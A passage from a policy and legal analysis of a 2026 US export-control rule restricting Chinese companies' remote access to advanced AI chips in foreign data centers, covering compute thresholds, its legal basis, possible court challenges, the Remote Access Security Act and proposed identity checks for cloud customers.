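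BIS had been more lenient in its May 31 guidance, telling bona fide data-center operators that they could keep using chips they had already installed as long as they otherwise followed the EAR (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026).

The 90 days apply only to existing data-center services. Companies with pending chip sales have a separate allowance, which Morrison Foerster says lasts 30 days and covers only qualifying shipments already on their way. Johnson instead describes the 90 days as a period for those companies.

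### How much computing power the threshold allows

An H100 can perform 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, according to Nvidia's published specifications. Its TPP is therefore 1,979 × 8 = 15,832, and the threshold works out at

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 chips.

A data center could rent 757 H100s to Chinese companies and stay just under the limit. The Hangzhou company's 1,000 chips would total 15.8 million TPP, about a third above the limit.

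Newer chips reach the threshold in much smaller numbers. Nvidia sells its Blackwell chips in racks of 72. The figures below again use Nvidia's published peak speeds.

| Hardware | TPP | Number needed to reach 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| H100 chip | 15,832 | 758 |
| GB200 rack (72 chips) | About 2.9 million | 4.2 |
| GB300 rack (72 chips) | About 4.3 million | 2.8 |

Three GB300 racks are therefore enough to require a license. Nscale's 2,304 B200s in Norway, the smallest of the four rentals that journalists have described in the most detail, are about seven times the threshold.

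To estimate what a customer could train with computing power at the threshold, assume that the chips use 16-bit numbers, run without interruption for 90 days and achieve 40 percent of their peak speed. Dividing 12,000,000 by 16 gives 750,000 trillion operations a second, or 7.5 × 10^17. Ninety days is 7.8 million seconds, so the total is

7.5 × 10^17 × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10^6 ≈ 2.3 × 10^24 operations.

Training with 8-bit numbers would roughly double that. Breakdowns, or a lower share of peak speed, would reduce it.

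This is far too little to train a leading model. Epoch AI estimates that the American company xAI used about 5 × 10^26 operations to train Grok 4 in 2025, more than 200 times as many. A customer computing at the threshold with 16-bit numbers would need about 50 years to match that run. The leading models of late 2026 probably took even more computing power.

The threshold still allows customers to train models that were impressive not long ago. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model, released in December 2024, took 2.79 million chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 with the same peak speed at this kind of arithmetic. A cluster of 758 H100s supplies about 1.64 million chip-hours in 90 days, so it could repeat the run in about five months. A customer could also use such a cluster to adapt an existing model, which takes much less computing power than training one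 from scratch.

The threshold limits how much computing power a data center supplies at one time, not a customer's total use. A company can rent 700 H100s for two years without a license, even though it gets almost twice as many chip-hours as one that rents 3,000 for three months.

Customers might also try to stay under the threshold by dividing their work among several sites, so BIS counts "linked data centers" together. Morrison Foerster describes these as facilities on a network that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Two buildings that one provider runs as a single cloud region would probably count as linked. However, a Chinese company could rent 750 H100s from each of ten independent providers in ten countries, and those sites probably would not be counted together.

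Splitting a training run across sites slows it down, because chips that train one model together exchange data constantly and the connections between sites are long. A customer that built fast links between the ten sites might also turn them into linked data centers. But the work of *running* a finished model is easy to divide, since each site can answer different users' questions. The threshold should therefore be more effective against large training runs than against a chatbot service that uses many small clusters.

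It is less clear whether the threshold applies to each customer from D:5 countries and Macau separately or to all of them together. Morrison Foerster describes it as applying to computing power for "companies" from those places, while Wiley refers to computing power for "an entity". A data center with 100 small Chinese customers renting ten H100s each would need a license if the threshold covers them together, but would be far below it if each is counted separately. Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and the method of adding up computing power to be key issues in the public comments.

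### The exemption and the review of applications

The license requirement does not apply to commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that a website shows each user. BIS cites online retailers and social media companies as examples, and it argues that recommender systems do not pose the same threat to national security. The exemption could benefit ByteDance, whose TikTok app depends on recommendations, and Chinese shopping sites with customers abroad.

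It could also be difficult to police. The chips that train a recommender system can train a chatbot the next week, and cloud providers often cannot see what their customers are running. A provider could reserve a separate cluster for recommendations and write that limit into the contract, but it would need a way to check that the customer was complying. Both kinds of system can also use similar neural networks, so a list of the customer's software might not show which kind the customer is training.

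BIS will review all other license applications case by case, with no presumption of denial. This is more lenient than the chip-licensing rule it published in January (Federal Register, 2026), which kept a presumption of denial for exports to Chinese-headquartered companies outside China. ByteDance would therefore have a better chance of renting chips from a Malaysian provider than of importing them for its own subsidiary in Malaysia.

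The difference is defensible because an independent provider keeps control of the chips and can cut off a customer that breaks the terms. But case-by-case review makes the rule's effect hard to predict. Under the same text, BIS could approve most existing rentals with a few conditions or refuse nearly all of them.

### Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil

The rule's other main control depends only on the destination. Shipping advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or transferring them within any of those countries, now requires a license. BIS says these countries have "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The secretary of commerce can add countries after consulting the secretary of state or the president's national security adviser.

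This control mainly addresses smuggling. A dealer in Singapore that bought chips and secretly sent them on to Shenzhen was already breaking the law, but if the original sale did not need a license, BIS had little chance to examine the buyer beforehand. Now a license applicant has to explain the sale before the chips arrive.

Companies that are headquartered in the United States, or whose ultimate parent is, can receive chips in the five countries without this license. The exemption depends on reports, which Stan (2026) says are monthly in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. Morrison Foerster says whoever exports, reexports or transfers the chips must file the reports.

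The exemption does not cover the new control on remote access. The table shows how the two requirements combine for a new shipment of 1,000 H100s, assuming the supplier knows who the data center's customers will be.

| Data center and its customer | License because of the country | License because of remote access |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysian company in Malaysia, serving a local bank | Yes | No |
| Malaysian company in Malaysia, serving the Hangzhou company | Yes | Yes |
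| US company in Malaysia, serving a local bank | No, if the exporter files the reports | No |
| US company in Malaysia, serving the Hangzhou company | No, if the exporter files the reports | Yes |
| Japanese company in Japan, serving the Hangzhou company | No | Yes |

This arrangement favors American cloud companies in the five countries. A Malaysian provider has to wait for a license even if it has no Chinese customers, while an American competitor in Malaysia does not. Other foreign providers, including the British company Nscale in Indonesia, face the same disadvantage.

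BIS also warned that it would consider import restrictions, new license requirements for chips and a lower status in the US export-control system for countries whose governments tolerate evasion. Foreign companies involved in evasion could go on the Entity List or face temporary export bans. These threats give countries such as Malaysia a reason to help investigate suspicious data centers, though their governments might resent having to enforce American rules.

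Factories that make or package advanced chips must presume that certain designs are restricted AI chips unless they can show otherwise. The rule also gives them fewer ways to overcome that presumption if the designer is in certain countries or its ultimate parent is headquartered there. A company that could not buy or rent Nvidia chips might otherwise have found it easier to order its own from a factory in Taiwan. The rule formally repeals most of the January 2025 framework for AI chips and model weights.

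### Earlier conditions on remote use

BIS had restricted remote use before by attaching conditions to the sale of hardware, as in the license exception for computers that came up in its 2009 opinion. The January 2026 rule applied the same method to AI chips. It offered case-by-case review to exporters that wanted to send China or Macau chips with a TPP below 21,000 and limited memory bandwidth, such as Nvidia's H200. The applicant had to satisfy several conditions, and some of them dealt directly with remote access:

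- The company receiving the chips had to screen its customers rigorously and prevent unauthorized parties from using the chips remotely.
- The application had to describe the measures for checking customers and for physical security.
- The data center had to manage and limit infrastructure as a service, including AI training and the running of finished models, to prevent unauthorized access.
- The applicant had to list the remote users located in, or with an ultimate parent in, Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela.

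The January rule required safeguards against remote access only for chips that needed a license. A data center in Shenzhen that received H200s under the January policy had to screen its remote customers, but an independent data center in Johor could buy more powerful Blackwell chips without a license and rent them to many of the same companies. BIS could not impose similar conditions on the Johor data center because it had no license to attach them to.

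The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had also tried approving data centers in advance. Its October 2024 rule, *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization*, let trusted data centers in specified countries receive advanced chips without a separate license for each shipment. The program rewarded operators that accepted BIS's requirements, but it could do little about operators that never needed BIS's approval.

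The November rule partly fills that gap by requiring more licenses. If BIS approves an application from a provider in Malaysia, it could limit how many chips Chinese customers use, require the provider to report on them, or exclude particular companies. For a provider in Japan or Norway, BIS can set such conditions only if the provider plans to serve Chinese customers above the threshold or the chips need a license for another reason.

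### Who wrote the rule, and the first reactions

The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). BIS normally writes its own regulations. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

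The press release does not explain why BIS gave up the drafting. The Commerce Department was under pressure at the time. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule*, which relied on two people familiar with the process, said the measure could help the department answer its critics. Whoever drafted the text, BIS still has to interpret it, process the applications and investigate violations.

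Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, reports that the administration issued the rule on the day President Trump left for Asia, where he expected to meet Xi Jinping. Jensen Huang had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive the week before, following scrutiny of his ties to a former executive of the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed. Officials had already been working on a remote-access rule for some time, so neither event necessarily explains the timing.

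Many lawmakers already thought export controls were too weak, according to Tang, and senators were considering bills that would let Congress review sales of advanced chips to China. The new rule is unlikely to satisfy all of them, because BIS can still approve rentals and Chinese companies can still rent below the threshold.

Industry lawyers focused on compliance costs and the rule's scope. Morrison Foerster expects major consequences for many kinds of businesses and advises them to review their customer checks, contracts and supply chains. It also suggests that providers with several sites consider separating the computing power that serves Chinese customers from the rest. Doing so could make it easier to show they are below the threshold, but it could also leave chips idle, because cloud companies save money by moving work to whichever machines are free.

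Wiley's sharpest criticism is that the rule makes "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier data-center projects that gave Chinese companies remote access. The law firm says US export controls did not previously bar data centers from providing such access. The disagreement matters to a provider that signed a five-year contract in 2025 on its lawyers' advice, because BIS could treat the provider as adjusting to a new rule or as having already been breaking an old one.

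BIS is accepting comments until January 19, 2027, and could revise the rule in response. Existing providers need licenses just four weeks after that deadline, so most will probably have to apply, or drop their Chinese customers, before they know whether BIS will change the threshold.

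## Is the rule lawful under the Act, and is the bill still needed?

The November 2026 rule is probably lawful as it applies to new shipments of chips. Its legal basis is weaker when a foreign data center assigns chips it already owns to a new Chinese customer, and weakest when the data center keeps serving a Chinese customer it had before the rule. Courts may never settle the question, because the Export Control Reform Act blocks most lawsuits over export rules. The Remote Access Security Act (RASA) would still add clear authority over existing rentals and over chips inside the United States.

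The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can require a license for an export, a reexport or an in-country transfer. If none of these takes place, it needs another legal power to require a license. To test the rule, suppose an independent Malaysian provider rents 1,000 H100s to a company in Hangzhou that is building a shopping assistant. The rental exceeds the rule's threshold. BIS's older control on services does not apply because the rental has no link to weapons or military intelligence.

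### New chips

Suppose first that the provider has signed the contract but does not have the chips yet. It orders them from a dealer who has seen the contract, and the chips travel from Taiwan to Malaysia. That shipment is a reexport, so BIS can require a license without arguing that the rental is an export.

The new element is that BIS requires the license because of what the buyer will do with the chips. BIS has long used such end-use controls. In *Federal Express Corporation v. United States Department of Commerce* (2022), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, explained that Congress kept the existing regulations in force when it passed the Act in 2018.

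Every end-use control is aimed at something beyond the shipment, which would weaken an objection that BIS is using the shipment as a pretext for regulating a service. If BIS can block a pump shipment because the buyer will use the pump to make nerve gas, it can presumably block a chip shipment because the buyer will rent the chip to a company that could not freely import it. BIS argues that large amounts of computing power could support weapons programs, one of the Act's stated concerns, and judges rarely second-guess that kind of prediction.

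### A new customer for installed chips

Now suppose the chips have been in Malaysia for a year, serving local banks, and the provider reassigns them to the Hangzhou company. The chips do not cross a border, so there is no export or reexport. BIS has to show an in-country transfer, which occurs when an item's "end-use or end user" changes "within the same foreign country", even if the item does not move.

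That wording favors BIS. The chips once processed bank records and now train an AI model for a Chinese company, so both their use and their user have changed in the ordinary sense of those words.

BIS may not need to prove that the Hangzhou company is the user. Morrison Foerster describes the rule as covering a change from a permitted end use to "providing access above the threshold". On that view, the provider is always the one using the chips, and its end use changes when it begins using them to supply a large Chinese customer.

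The provider could reply that it bought the chips to run a cloud service and is still running one. If every new customer changed the end use, a busy cloud company would make thousands of transfers a day. BIS could answer that most of those transfers would not need a license, just as most exports do not.

The provider could also argue that its customer is not an end user. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) have long described an end user as the person abroad who receives an item and ultimately uses it. A cloud customer does not receive the chip, and for that reason BIS said in a 2009 opinion that computing capacity falls outside the EAR.

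The provider could also argue that the change did not happen "within the same foreign country", because the old customers are in Malaysia and the new one is in China. BIS would say that the phrase describes where the chips are. BIS's reading is more natural, because the Act already has a separate term for items that move between countries.

BIS's position is reasonable, but a court that read the definition without deferring to BIS could accept or reject it. The outcome would also depend on the facts, since a new user is easier to identify on a reserved block of servers than in a pool that many customers share.

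### Customers from before the rule

BIS's position is hardest to defend if the Hangzhou company has been renting the chips since early 2025 under a five-year contract. An in-country transfer requires a change, and the only change on November 19, 2026, when the rule took effect, was in the law. The chips, the owner, the customer and the work were the same as the day before.

The Bureau of Industry and Security nevertheless requires any such data center that "wishes to continue providing these services" to get a license within 90 days. That wording describes a continuing service and does not identify a new transfer.

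BIS could argue that the transfer took place in 2025, when the customer first got access. On this theory, the rental and many others like it may have been unlawful from the start under BIS's 2023 control on chips for Chinese-headquartered companies.

Morrison Foerster calls the rule's claims about the legal status of such earlier projects "contestable". If BIS means that ordinary rentals already needed licenses, the criticism is sound, because BIS's published opinions and its May 2026 guidance on installed chips suggested that they did not. As late as July, Freshfields was advising clients that US export controls did not generally prohibit data centers from selling remote access to customers who could not receive the chips.

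Whether those old rentals were lawful matters because the Act bans knowingly dealing in items involved in a violation. If a rental was unlawful in 2025, people who learn of that and keep the servers running could be breaking the law. If it was lawful, BIS cannot use this ban to stop it.

BIS has a better argument when a rental changes. If the customer extends its contract, takes more chips or moves to a newer cluster, BIS could treat that as a new transfer. Cloud customers do these things often, so the number of unchanged rentals should shrink over time.

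The weak legal basis also matters less in practice because the rule threatens future export restrictions, and BIS's power over future exports is not in doubt. BIS could put a provider that misses the deadline on the Entity List. A company can be listed without having broken a rule if "specific and articulable facts" give reasonable cause to believe that it is involved in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy, a test quoted in the D.C. Circuit's *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Raimondo* (2022). BIS could therefore put heavy pressure on a provider even if it had no power to fine the provider for continuing an old contract.

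### How much the old opinions and the pending bill prove

BIS's own opinions are the best evidence against the rule's treatment of installed chips. When Congress writes an existing regulation into a new law, courts often presume that it knew how the agency interpreted the regulation. The D.C. Circuit applied that presumption in BIS's favor in the Federal Express case. A provider could use it against BIS, because by 2018 the agency had maintained for nine years that supplying computing capacity was outside the EAR, and Congress did not change that position.

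The argument is limited because the opinions answered individual applicants and did not consider whether a chip's end user had changed. Congress also kept BIS's earlier administrative actions in effect only until the agency modified or replaced them. BIS can change its position, but only within the powers the Act gives it.

Senator Dave McCormick, a sponsor of RASA, went further than the old opinions when he said in his office's press release that BIS "has no authority to require a license" for remote training. The release also makes a more careful claim, that the Act "does not explicitly address remote access". BIS could accept that claim and still defend its rule, which regulates the hardware.

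A senator's description in 2025 is weak evidence of what Congress meant in 2018, and sponsors have a reason to emphasize the gap their bill would fill. Lawmakers' statements are also mixed. In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), chairman John Moolenaar welcomed the new rule and did not question BIS's authority to issue it.

The D.C. Circuit has rejected an argument based on a pending bill. BIS put Changji Esquel, which runs a spinning mill in Xinjiang, on the Entity List in 2020 over alleged forced labor, which the company denies. Changji argued that the Act allowed listings for reasons such as weapons and terrorism but not for human rights. Both chambers of Congress had passed versions of a bill adding human rights abuses to the relevant section, and Changji argued that this would have been pointless if BIS already had the power.

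The D.C. Circuit answered that the bill would still be useful because it would settle the dispute. The bill would also have required BIS to do something it was otherwise only allowed to do. In any case, the court said, what Congress does after passing a law is not a legitimate guide to what the law means.

RASA, too, would have a purpose even if the November rule is entirely lawful, because it would settle the dispute over installed chips and add power over chips in American data centers. Congress's consideration of the bill should therefore carry little weight against the rule in court.

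### How a company could challenge the rule

Companies usually challenge federal regulations under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), which lets courts strike down rules that exceed an agency's powers. Section 4821 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code exempts BIS's functions under the Export Control Reform Act from both that review and the usual comment period, with two exceptions. A company therefore cannot bring an ordinary APA suit claiming BIS misread the Act.

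It can still ask a court to find the rule *ultra vires*, meaning beyond the agency's powers. The D.C. Circuit allows such a claim if

- Congress has not expressly ruled out all judicial review,
- the plaintiff has no other way to get its claim reviewed, and
- the agency has plainly exceeded its powers and violated a "clear and mandatory" prohibition.

Neither side in the Federal Express case disputed that the Act met the first two conditions, so only the last was at issue. BIS had accused FedEx of 53 violations for carrying aircraft parts and other equipment to recipients in France and Pakistan without the required licenses. FedEx's screening software had missed the recipients because it checked only for exact matches with names on the Entity List. FedEx paid $500,000 to settle, then sued, arguing that BIS could not hold a company liable for aiding a violation it did not know about.

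FedEx lost its ultra vires claim in the D.C. Circuit. The court said that such a claim needs more than an ordinary mistake in interpreting a statute, and compared it to a "Hail Mary pass", a desperate long throw in American football. The decision also means that a company that helps a cloud provider's data center make an unlicensed transfer, such as a firm that installs or maintains its servers, could face civil penalties even if it did not know the transfer was illegal.

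Under this standard, a challenge to the rule as applied to new shipments would almost certainly fail. A challenge over a new customer for installed chips would probably fail too, because BIS has a plausible reading of "end-use or end user". A provider with an unchanged contract would have the best case, but it would still need to find a clear prohibition in the Act. The Act neither expressly authorizes BIS to license the continued use of a chip nor expressly forbids it.

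BIS would also rely on its power to take "any other action as is necessary to carry out this subchapter". The D.C. Circuit read those words broadly in the Changji case, holding that they allowed BIS to list companies for human rights abuses. But the listing still restricted exports to Changji, so the court was accepting a new reason for controlling exports. It did not say that BIS could control something other than an export, a reexport or an in-country transfer. A provider could argue that this difference is decisive.

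To stop the rule before its February 17, 2027, deadline, a provider would need a preliminary injunction, a court order that applies while the case continues. It would have to show that it was likely to win, that it would suffer irreparable harm without the order, and that fairness and the public interest favored it. Changji failed to get one because the court thought it unlikely to win. A data center about to lose its largest customer could probably show serious harm, but it would have the same difficulty showing that it was likely to win.

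A company might do better to wait for BIS to penalize it before challenging the rule. One of the two exceptions in section 4821 refers to the Act's provisions on civil penalties, which may give a fined company more procedural protection. In a 1993 case involving Iran Air, under an earlier export law, the D.C. Circuit applied ordinary APA review to a dispute over BIS's penalty rules. A company could also argue in its defense that it had no fair warning, especially if BIS penalized it for a rental that predated the rule.

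Few companies are likely to choose that route, because they would have to risk a fine and their supply of chips to get a better hearing. BIS also settles many cases, and a company that settles may have to give up its right to go to court, as FedEx did twice.

No lawsuit over the rule had appeared in news coverage by early December 2026. Companies can first raise objections in public comments. Morrison Foerster suggests they could also work through trade associations. Some providers may prefer this, because a comment describing their own Chinese contracts would show BIS which rentals to investigate.

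### What Loper Bright changes

For forty years, under the 1984 *Chevron* decision, courts generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* on June 28, 2024, and judges now decide for themselves what such laws mean. This seems to weaken BIS's position, because the rule on installed chips depends on an ambiguous definition.

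But the Supreme Court based *Loper Bright* on section 706 of the APA, and the Export Control Reform Act exempts BIS's functions from that section. The D.C. Circuit also made clear in 2022 that the ultra vires test was harder for challengers than *Chevron* was. A company that challenged the rule before BIS enforced it would still have to show an extreme error. *Loper Bright* would help the company more in a penalty case with ordinary review, where judges could decide the meaning of "end user" themselves and might be skeptical of an agency that had changed its position.

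Courts have a separate tradition of deferring to the government on national security and foreign policy, and legal scholars disagree about how strong it remains. Moloney (2025), in *BIS Meets Loper Bright*, expects courts to keep upholding BIS's broad judgments about which foreign companies threaten national security. Donohue (2026), a law professor at Georgetown, finds that courts have become less willing to defer in areas that involve national security.

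Moloney's prediction fits new shipments best, because that dispute would be about whether Chinese access to computing power is dangerous. BIS has expertise and intelligence on that subject that judges lack. A court has less reason to defer to BIS on whether a cloud customer is an "end user", because that is a question about the meaning of words.

Challengers could also use the rule's unusual drafting to argue that courts owe it less deference. In the Federal Express case, the D.C. Circuit deferred to the judgments of the agency in charge of export controls. That agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, has said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote this rule. The argument would probably fail, because the Act gives its main powers to the president, and courts defer to the executive branch as a whole on foreign affairs.

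### What the bill would add

The table compares the rule, which already restricts some rentals, with RASA, which would only authorize restrictions.

| Feature | November 2026 rule | Remote Access Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Existing power over exports, reexports and in-country transfers | New power over remote access itself |
| Chips covered | Advanced AI chips in foreign data centers or on their way to them | Any chip under US jurisdiction (House) or on the Commerce Control List (Senate), including chips in the United States |
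| Services covered | Direct or indirect access to computing power, except for commercial recommender systems | Any network access (House) or infrastructure as a service only (Senate) |
| Threshold | More than 12 million TPP at one data center or a linked group | None in the bill; BIS could set one |
| Ease of repeal | BIS can withdraw it with another rule | Congress would have to repeal the power, though the Senate version expires after 10 years; BIS could withdraw any rule it made under the power |

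BIS could lower the threshold or add more kinds of chips by amending the rule, so it does not need the bill for either. It needs new authority to control remote access to a chip that never leaves the United States. The bill would also give BIS a sound basis for requiring licenses for rentals that began before the rule, because the foreign customer's access would itself be the controlled event and BIS would no longer have to identify a change of use or user.

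RASA would also make it easier to act against customers. Under the November rule, whoever ships or transfers the chips needs the license. BIS could accuse a Chinese customer of causing or aiding a violation, but it would first have to show that the provider had made an unlicensed transfer. Under RASA, BIS could write a rule that applied directly to the customer's access, though collecting a fine from a company in China would still be difficult.

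A statute would last longer than the present rule, but it would not guarantee lasting restrictions. BIS could abandon the remote-access rule as quickly as it abandoned its January 2025 framework for AI chips. Section 4821 requires the president to notify two congressional committees before amending the EAR, but the committees cannot veto the change. Even if RASA became law, a future administration could choose not to use the power it grants.

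Passing the bill could weaken the rule. If the Act listed remote access as a separate activity, a provider could argue that Congress does not consider it an in-country transfer, and that BIS must therefore use the new power and meet its conditions. This argument would be stronger than one based on a pending bill, because courts read the parts of an enacted statute together.

The Senate version would cause BIS more difficulty because its scope is narrower and its risk test is stricter. A provider selling a managed training service could argue that Congress deliberately left such services out. Congressional leaders could avoid this problem by stating in the annual defense bill that the new power does not limit BIS's existing authority over exports, reexports and in-country transfers.

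## What applies when foreign customers rent chips inside the United States?

A provider generally does not need an export license to rent AI chips in an American data center to a Chinese company. The chips never leave the country, and the November 2026 rule is aimed at data centers abroad. The main attempt to regulate these rentals has relied on emergency powers. In January 2021 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to make cloud providers identify their foreign customers. In January 2024 the department proposed a rule that would also have made providers report large AI training runs. As of December 2026, it does not appear to have issued a final version.

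### Why a chip in Virginia needs no export license

Suppose the Hangzhou company rents 1,000 H100s in Virginia. The chips have not left the United States, so nobody has exported them. Bringing them from Taiwan to Virginia is not a reexport or an in-country transfer either, because both require a foreign destination.

The November 2026 rule does not change this, because its license requirement still applies only to exports, reexports and in-country transfers, which do not include sales within the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) describes the rule as covering items for data centers "wherever located", but that phrase refers to where the chips will be used. The rule's summary also refers to "overseas data centers", and the BIS press release to "data centers in third countries". A dealer in Texas can therefore sell 1,000 H100s to a provider in Virginia without a license,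 even if the dealer has seen the provider's contract with the Hangzhou company.

The phrase "wherever located" could still matter for chips that reach the United States indirectly. Suppose a manufacturer sends chips from Taiwan to Mexico, where a factory builds them into servers for a data center in Texas. The manufacturer knows that the data center will serve the Hangzhou company. The shipment to Mexico is a reexport, and read literally, the phrase includes Texas, so the manufacturer would need a license. BIS probably did not intend this, but companies with such supply chains have a reason to ask about it in their comments.

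American sites might also count toward the rule's threshold of 12 million TPP. If a provider links 500 H100s in Virginia with 500 in Malaysia and rents them all to the Hangzhou company, each site supplies about 7.9 million TPP, for a total of 15.8 million. Morrison Foerster's description of "linked data centers" does not limit them to foreign sites. If BIS counts both sites, the provider needs a license to send the chips to Malaysia but still does not need one for the chips in Virginia.

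BIS's older control on chips for Chinese-headquartered companies also does not apply inside the United States, as Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement* confirms. That control would not prevent a Chinese company's American subsidiary from buying the chips outright for a building in California.

A provider in Malaysia now needs a license to rent 1,000 chips to the Hangzhou company, while a provider in Virginia does not. A cloud company with data centers in both places could keep the customer by moving the customer's work to Virginia. Because the Virginia provider needs no license, BIS cannot impose license conditions on it, and the provider does not have to file the list of remote users that BIS requires for some chip exports to China.

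The provider must still comply with sanctions and with the controls on Americans' support for certain weapons and military-intelligence users. It may also need a license to send the customer controlled software or technology, even though the rental itself does not need one.

### Executive Order 13984

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) lets the president restrict dealings with foreigners during a national emergency, whether or not an item leaves the country. President Trump relied on it to issue Executive Order 13984 on January 19, 2021, the day before his first term ended.

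The order, Trump's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2021), concerned hackers and did not mention AI. Foreign hackers were renting American servers to steal data and attack infrastructure, then moving to other servers before investigators could obtain records. Foreign resellers made the hackers harder to trace. The order extended a national emergency over cyberattacks, first declared in April 2015. O'Brien (2021), in *Statement from National Security Advisor Robert C. O'Brien*, said the order closed a "longstanding, critical, security loophole".

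Trump gave the secretary of commerce 180 days to propose rules for verifying the identities of foreign customers and cutting off some of them. The Commerce Department asked for preliminary comments in September 2021, after the deadline, and published its proposal on January 29, 2024.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) would put its new requirements in a separate part of the Commerce Department's regulations, outside the Export Administration Regulations. The proposal is not an export control, although BIS published it. Since 2022, BIS has also run a program under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) to protect American information and communications systems from foreign adversaries.

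The proposal covers any US person that offers infrastructure as a service (IaaS), including the foreign branches of American companies but not their foreign subsidiaries. An American cloud company would have to check customers at a Malaysian branch, but not at a company it had incorporated in Malaysia. The definition of IaaS includes free trials, servers that one customer rents in full, and services in which the provider manages part of the system, so a provider could not avoid the requirements just by adding some management to a chip rental.

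### From opening an account to closing it

Under the proposal, if the Hangzhou company applied for an account in Virginia, the provider would first collect its name, address, email addresses, telephone numbers, IP addresses, and means and source of payment. American applicants would have to supply the same information, since the provider needs to tell who is foreign. The provider would also identify the customer's "beneficial owners", meaning individuals who exercise substantial control over it or own at least 25 percent of it. The executive order had also listed national identification numbers, but the Commerce Department left them out because it considered collecting them unduly burdensome.

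Next, the provider would verify the identity of foreign customers and foreign beneficial owners. It could use documents, other evidence or both, as long as it formed a "reasonable belief" about who they were. It would need a procedure for refusing, monitoring or closing accounts when verification failed, and it would keep its records for two years after the customer last used or closed the account. Every year it would certify to the department that it had updated its program and report how often it had failed to verify a foreign customer.

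These checks would not always reveal a Chinese parent company. The definition of a beneficial owner covers only individuals, and a large company may have no individual owner with a 25 percent stake. If a Chinese company rented chips through a subsidiary in Singapore, the provider might record the executives who controlled the subsidiary and learn little about the parent. BIS's chip rules depend on where the ultimate parent is headquartered, which is a better test for finding Chinese companies.

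A provider that sells capacity to a foreign reseller may not know who ends up using it. Under the proposal, an American provider could deal only with foreign resellers that ran their own identity checks to the same standards. The provider would have to give the department a copy of a reseller's identity-check program within 10 days of a request. If the provider received evidence that a reseller was not following its program, it would have 30 days to end the relationship. American resellers would count as providers, though they could adopt the program of the company whose capacity they sold.

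The requirement to report training runs came from Executive Order 14110, President Biden's October 2023 order on AI. A provider would have to file a report if it knew that a transaction could let a foreign person train a large AI model capable of helping with "malicious cyber-enabled activity", such as finding software vulnerabilities or spreading disinformation. Awareness of a high probability would count as knowledge, as it does under the export rules. The report would identify the customer and disclose the existence of the training run. Foreign resellers would report to the American provider, which would pass the information on.

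The Commerce Department planned to set the technical threshold for these reports later. Executive Order 14110 contained a provisional threshold of 10^26 computational operations, which the Hangzhou company's 1,000 chips would take about eight years to reach. Even a customer above the threshold could proceed with its training run, because the proposal required only a report, not a license. The requirement was also the same for a customer from China as for one from Germany.

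The department would have a separate power to make providers refuse accounts or put conditions on them. It could use this power against

- a foreign person with a pattern of using American cloud services for malicious cyber activity, or of supplying them to others who did, or
- anyone in a foreign country where a significant number of people did these things.

Before using it, the department would investigate, consult other departments, and consider the effect on legitimate business and on American providers' ability to compete. Its decision would take effect 30 days after publication.

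If the Hangzhou company is only building a shopping assistant, it has no pattern of malicious activity. But it could still lose its account, and any accounts others opened on its behalf, if the department found enough hackers in China to justify a measure against the whole country. This is the only part of the proposal that could stop an ordinary AI rental, and it depends on evidence about hacking, not on how much computing power Chinese companies rent.

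### Cost, privacy and evasion

The department received 21 comments on its preliminary questions in 2021. Most commenters expected any identity requirement to burden providers, which usually collected little more than an email address and a payment method. The department responded by letting each provider design checks suited to its size and risks. A provider could also apply for an exemption from the identity requirements if it followed security practices that deterred abuse.

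The Bureau of Industry and Security estimated these costs for all affected companies combined:

| Cost | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Learning about the rule (once) | $22,575 | $3.0 million |
| Developing an identity program (once) | $188,800 | $17.3 million |
| Checking new customers (each year) | $77,880 | $71.5 million |
| Updating the program (each year) | $97,440 | $72.8 million |

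The low estimates start from a core group of 25 providers. The high ones add all 1,812 telecommunications resellers in the United States, although the department thought the rule would not affect most of them.

Both estimates may be too low for the largest cloud companies. They are based on each company checking 100 to 1,000 new accounts a year, at a cost of $39 and about 20 minutes of a manager's time per account. A provider that opened 1,000 foreign accounts a day would spend about $14 million a year at $39 per account, though it would probably automate much of the work.

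Commenters wanted the rule to be consistent with European and Californian data-protection law. The department said it had tried to ensure that the information either fell outside those laws or was exempt from them. It would also limit access to the records to employees who needed them. Other commenters were more worried that privacy law was hindering investigations, and asked for rules to help law enforcement obtain data on who had registered internet domains.

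Some commenters thought the effort would fail because skilled hackers know how to avoid identity checks. The 2024 proposal partly addresses this by covering foreign resellers and requiring providers to update their programs every year. The objection is weaker for AI training than for a hacker using a stolen identity to rent one cheap server for a day. At the Osaka rate of about $27,000 per chip per year, 1,000 chips would cost about $27 million a year, and a provider is likely to look more closely at a customer spending that much. A well-funded front company could still pass the checks.

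Commenters also warned that the threat of being cut off would drive foreign customers to providers in other countries. The requirement to consider American providers' competitiveness responds to this concern, but the department could still act.

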